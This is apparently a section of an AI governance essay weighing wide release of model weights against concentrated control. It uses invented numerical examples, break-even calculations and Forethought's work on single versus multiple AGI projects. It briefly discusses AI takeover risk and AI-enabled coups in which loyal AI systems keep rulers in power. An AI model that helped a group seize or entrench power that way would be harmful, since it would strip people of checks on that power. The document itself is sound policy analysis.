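Wide release turns out worst when AI is a general automator, the leader's model is far ahead of open-weight models, and the balance favors offense. Open-weight models are then too weak to restrain the leader but strong enough to arm attackers. The leader's better model may not protect people if defense against that kind of attack is inherently slow. After an attack, the leader would have a reason to take emergency powers and the means to enforce them. Keeping weights closed would probably also concentrate control, but without the attack.

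The ability needed to restrain a leader rises as the leader improves, while the ability needed to kill a great many people stays roughly constant. In an invented example, a model becomes dangerous once it can handle 40-hour tasks, and others can restrain the leader only if their model handles tasks at least half as long as the leader's. The length of task that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months.

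| Leader's model | Gap | Open-weight model | Restrains the leader? | Arms attackers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60-hour tasks | 3 months | 34-hour tasks | yes | no |
| 60-hour tasks | 6 months | 19-hour tasks | no | no |
| 200-hour tasks | 3 months | 112-hour tasks | yes | yes |
| 200-hour tasks | 6 months | 63-hour tasks | no | yes |

In the first row, wide release provides a check on concentrated power without the misuse danger. This ends as models improve, even if the gap between published models and the leader's stays the same. A rule that stopped publication once models could handle 40-hour tasks would keep attackers from getting the dangerous models, but by the time the leader's models could handle 200-hour tasks, the published ones would no longer restrain it. Restraining the leader would then require someone else to hold models close to its own in capability.

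### One project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, compares having a single holder of AGI with having a few by considering whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build it.

A single project would end the race among Western companies, but its effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling chips could give the United States a longer lead and therefore more time to pause, but China might respond by pooling its own. A single project would also have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them, though thieves would have more reason to attack it.

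The effect on power is clearer. A merged project would have no Western rival with the expertise to expose its misconduct or the competing products to force it to sell its best models to the public. It would also be closer to the government, since there is only one president for it to work with. Legal checks could limit its power, but they would be easier to ignore than competitors, and Forethought asks what would stop the project from ignoring them once it was strong enough.

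Forethought thinks merging projects would probably do more harm than good because of this concentration of power, but it stresses how uncertain this is. The conclusion could change if governments could only prevent theft by having a single project, or if regulation failed to stop several projects from racing. It also depends on AI takeover being fairly unlikely, and Forethought puts that risk at under 10%. Someone who thought it was much higher might accept a risk of dictatorship to avoid a race.

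This is a good argument for having several holders, but a much weaker one for having millions. A few capable projects are enough to create competition and mutual scrutiny. Adding more holders increases these benefits more slowly and makes it much harder to keep dangerous models from attackers.

Forethought also suggests ways to keep a leader from getting too far ahead, such as having a government make the leader sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) used for its best model. If effective computing power grew tenfold a year, rivals would be about a year behind. If AI research sped up and the growth became hundredfold a year, they would be about six months behind. The rule limits the leader's advantage in capability even when progress accelerates, whereas a fixed delay in months would let the advantage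 grow. But it requires a government willing and able to enforce it against the strongest company in the world.

### A break-even calculation

An example with invented numbers illustrates what a decision about release depends on. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone seizes power permanently if models stay closed, and wide release removes 30% of that risk. Release would then lower the annual risk by 0.3 percentage points, and the risk over 30 years from about 26% to 19%.

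Release also gives the model to 10,000 dangerous holders, people or groups who might use it to cause a disaster they could not otherwise cause. If such a disaster is as bad as a seizure of power, release does more good than harm only if each holder's yearly chance of causing one is below 0.003 ÷ 10,000, or 3 in 10 million. In general, the break-even chance is approximately *cf*/*n*, where *c* is the yearly chance of a seizure, *f* is the fraction of that chance that release removes (here *cf* = 0.003), and *n* is the number of dangerous holders.

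The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Yearly saving, in percentage points | Break-even chance per holder, per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 30 |
| Seizure chance is 0.1% | 0.03 | 3 |
| Seizure chance is 5% | 1.5 | 150 |
| Release removes 5% of the risk | 0.05 | 5 |
| Release removes 60% of the risk | 0.6 | 60 |
| 100 dangerous holders | 0.3 | 3,000 |
| A million dangerous holders | 0.3 | 0.3 |

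The number of dangerous holders has the widest range here and depends heavily on whom one counts. If only ten people would ever attempt mass murder, each could have up to a 3 in 10,000 chance of success before the expected harm of release outweighed its benefits. That is a low limit for people who are actively trying.

The fraction of the risk from concentrated power that release removes, *f*, depends mostly on the capability gap, while each holder's chance of causing a disaster depends mostly on the offense-defense balance. When the leader is too far ahead for anyone to restrain, *f* is close to zero, and so is the chance of disaster per holder at which release breaks even. Release then does little to check the leader, and even a small chance of disaster per holder makes it harmful on balance.

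The two disasters need not be equally bad. If a permanent tyranny were five times as bad as the attack, the break-even chance would rise to 15 in 10 million. If the attack were ten times as bad as the tyranny, it would fall to 3 in 100 million.

Recovery also matters, and a tyranny sustained by AI might be harder to recover from than a plague. Europe lost a third or more of its people to the Black Death and recovered over several generations. Dictatorships have usually ended too, often because a ruler died or supporters deserted. But Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that the leaders of an AI-enabled coup could replace even their closest allies with loyal AI systems, and might stay in power indefinitely by having AI pursue their goals.

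Suppose the world has a 10% chance of never recovering from the attack and a 50% chance of never recovering from the tyranny. Counting only permanent losses, the tyranny is five times as bad. But temporary losses also matter, because people die in them. If a permanent loss counts as 100 units of harm, a plague followed by recovery as 20, and a tyranny followed by recovery as 10, the attack has an expected harm of 28 and the tyranny 55. The tyranny is then only about twice as bad, and the break-even chance is about 6 in 10 million.

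An attack could itself lead to a seizure of power. If one disaster in five led to a seizure, and the two were equally bad, the original break-even chance would fall from 3 to 2.5 in 10 million. The calculation also assumes that release makes a seizure less likely. It might not if the person most likely to seize power is a head of state, who could download the model and remove its refusals.

### A few accountable holders

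Governments could give the strongest models to perhaps twenty institutions, such as legislatures, courts, rival developers and allied states, rather than to one holder or to everyone. Each institution would have its own copy and the chips to run it, and would answer to someone who could remove its leaders. Developers could still publish weaker models that posed little danger.

Suppose such a group removed 20% of the risk of a seizure instead of 30%, and each member had a one in a million chance each year of causing or enabling a disaster, for example by letting someone steal its copy. The group would cut the risk of a seizure by 0.2 percentage points and add only 0.002 points of disaster risk. With the earlier numbers, wide release would do better only if each of its 10,000 dangerous holders had less than about a 1 in 10 million chance each year of causing a disaster.

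The main objection is that the holders may collude. A 0.2% yearly chance that they agreed to rule together would cancel nearly the whole benefit. Even without conspiring, twenty institutions that disagreed about almost everything else could keep others out for decades if each sincerely believed the rest of the world was too dangerous to trust. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognizes five nuclear states and commits them to pursue disarmament. All five still have the weapons and oppose their spread, though they have been bitter rivals for much of that time.

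In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) uses game theory to study rivals racing toward AGI. He finds that shared dangers such as misuse could create conditions for them to cooperate on nonproliferation. This cooperation could help prevent a plague, but it could also protect the privileges of those who already have the technology.

Collusion is probably harder when the holders have different interests and answer to different people. A government could secretly give the same order to three companies in its country, but it would have more trouble commanding a group that included an opposition-led legislature and several foreign states. Any holder could also expose a plot, or break the group's monopoly by publishing the weights. But a holder might also publish them by mistake or for money, so this protection adds to the risk of misuse.

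Countries would also have to agree on who belongs. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* sets out a draft treaty for a shared project, and Forethought has discussed a model based on Intelsat, the international consortium that began running communications satellites in the 1960s. Under this model, countries would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure and work out membership and voting rules that could make an American-led coalition viable. The United States might be satisfied with a coalition it led, but Brazil and India would want to know whether their votes could ever block a decision.
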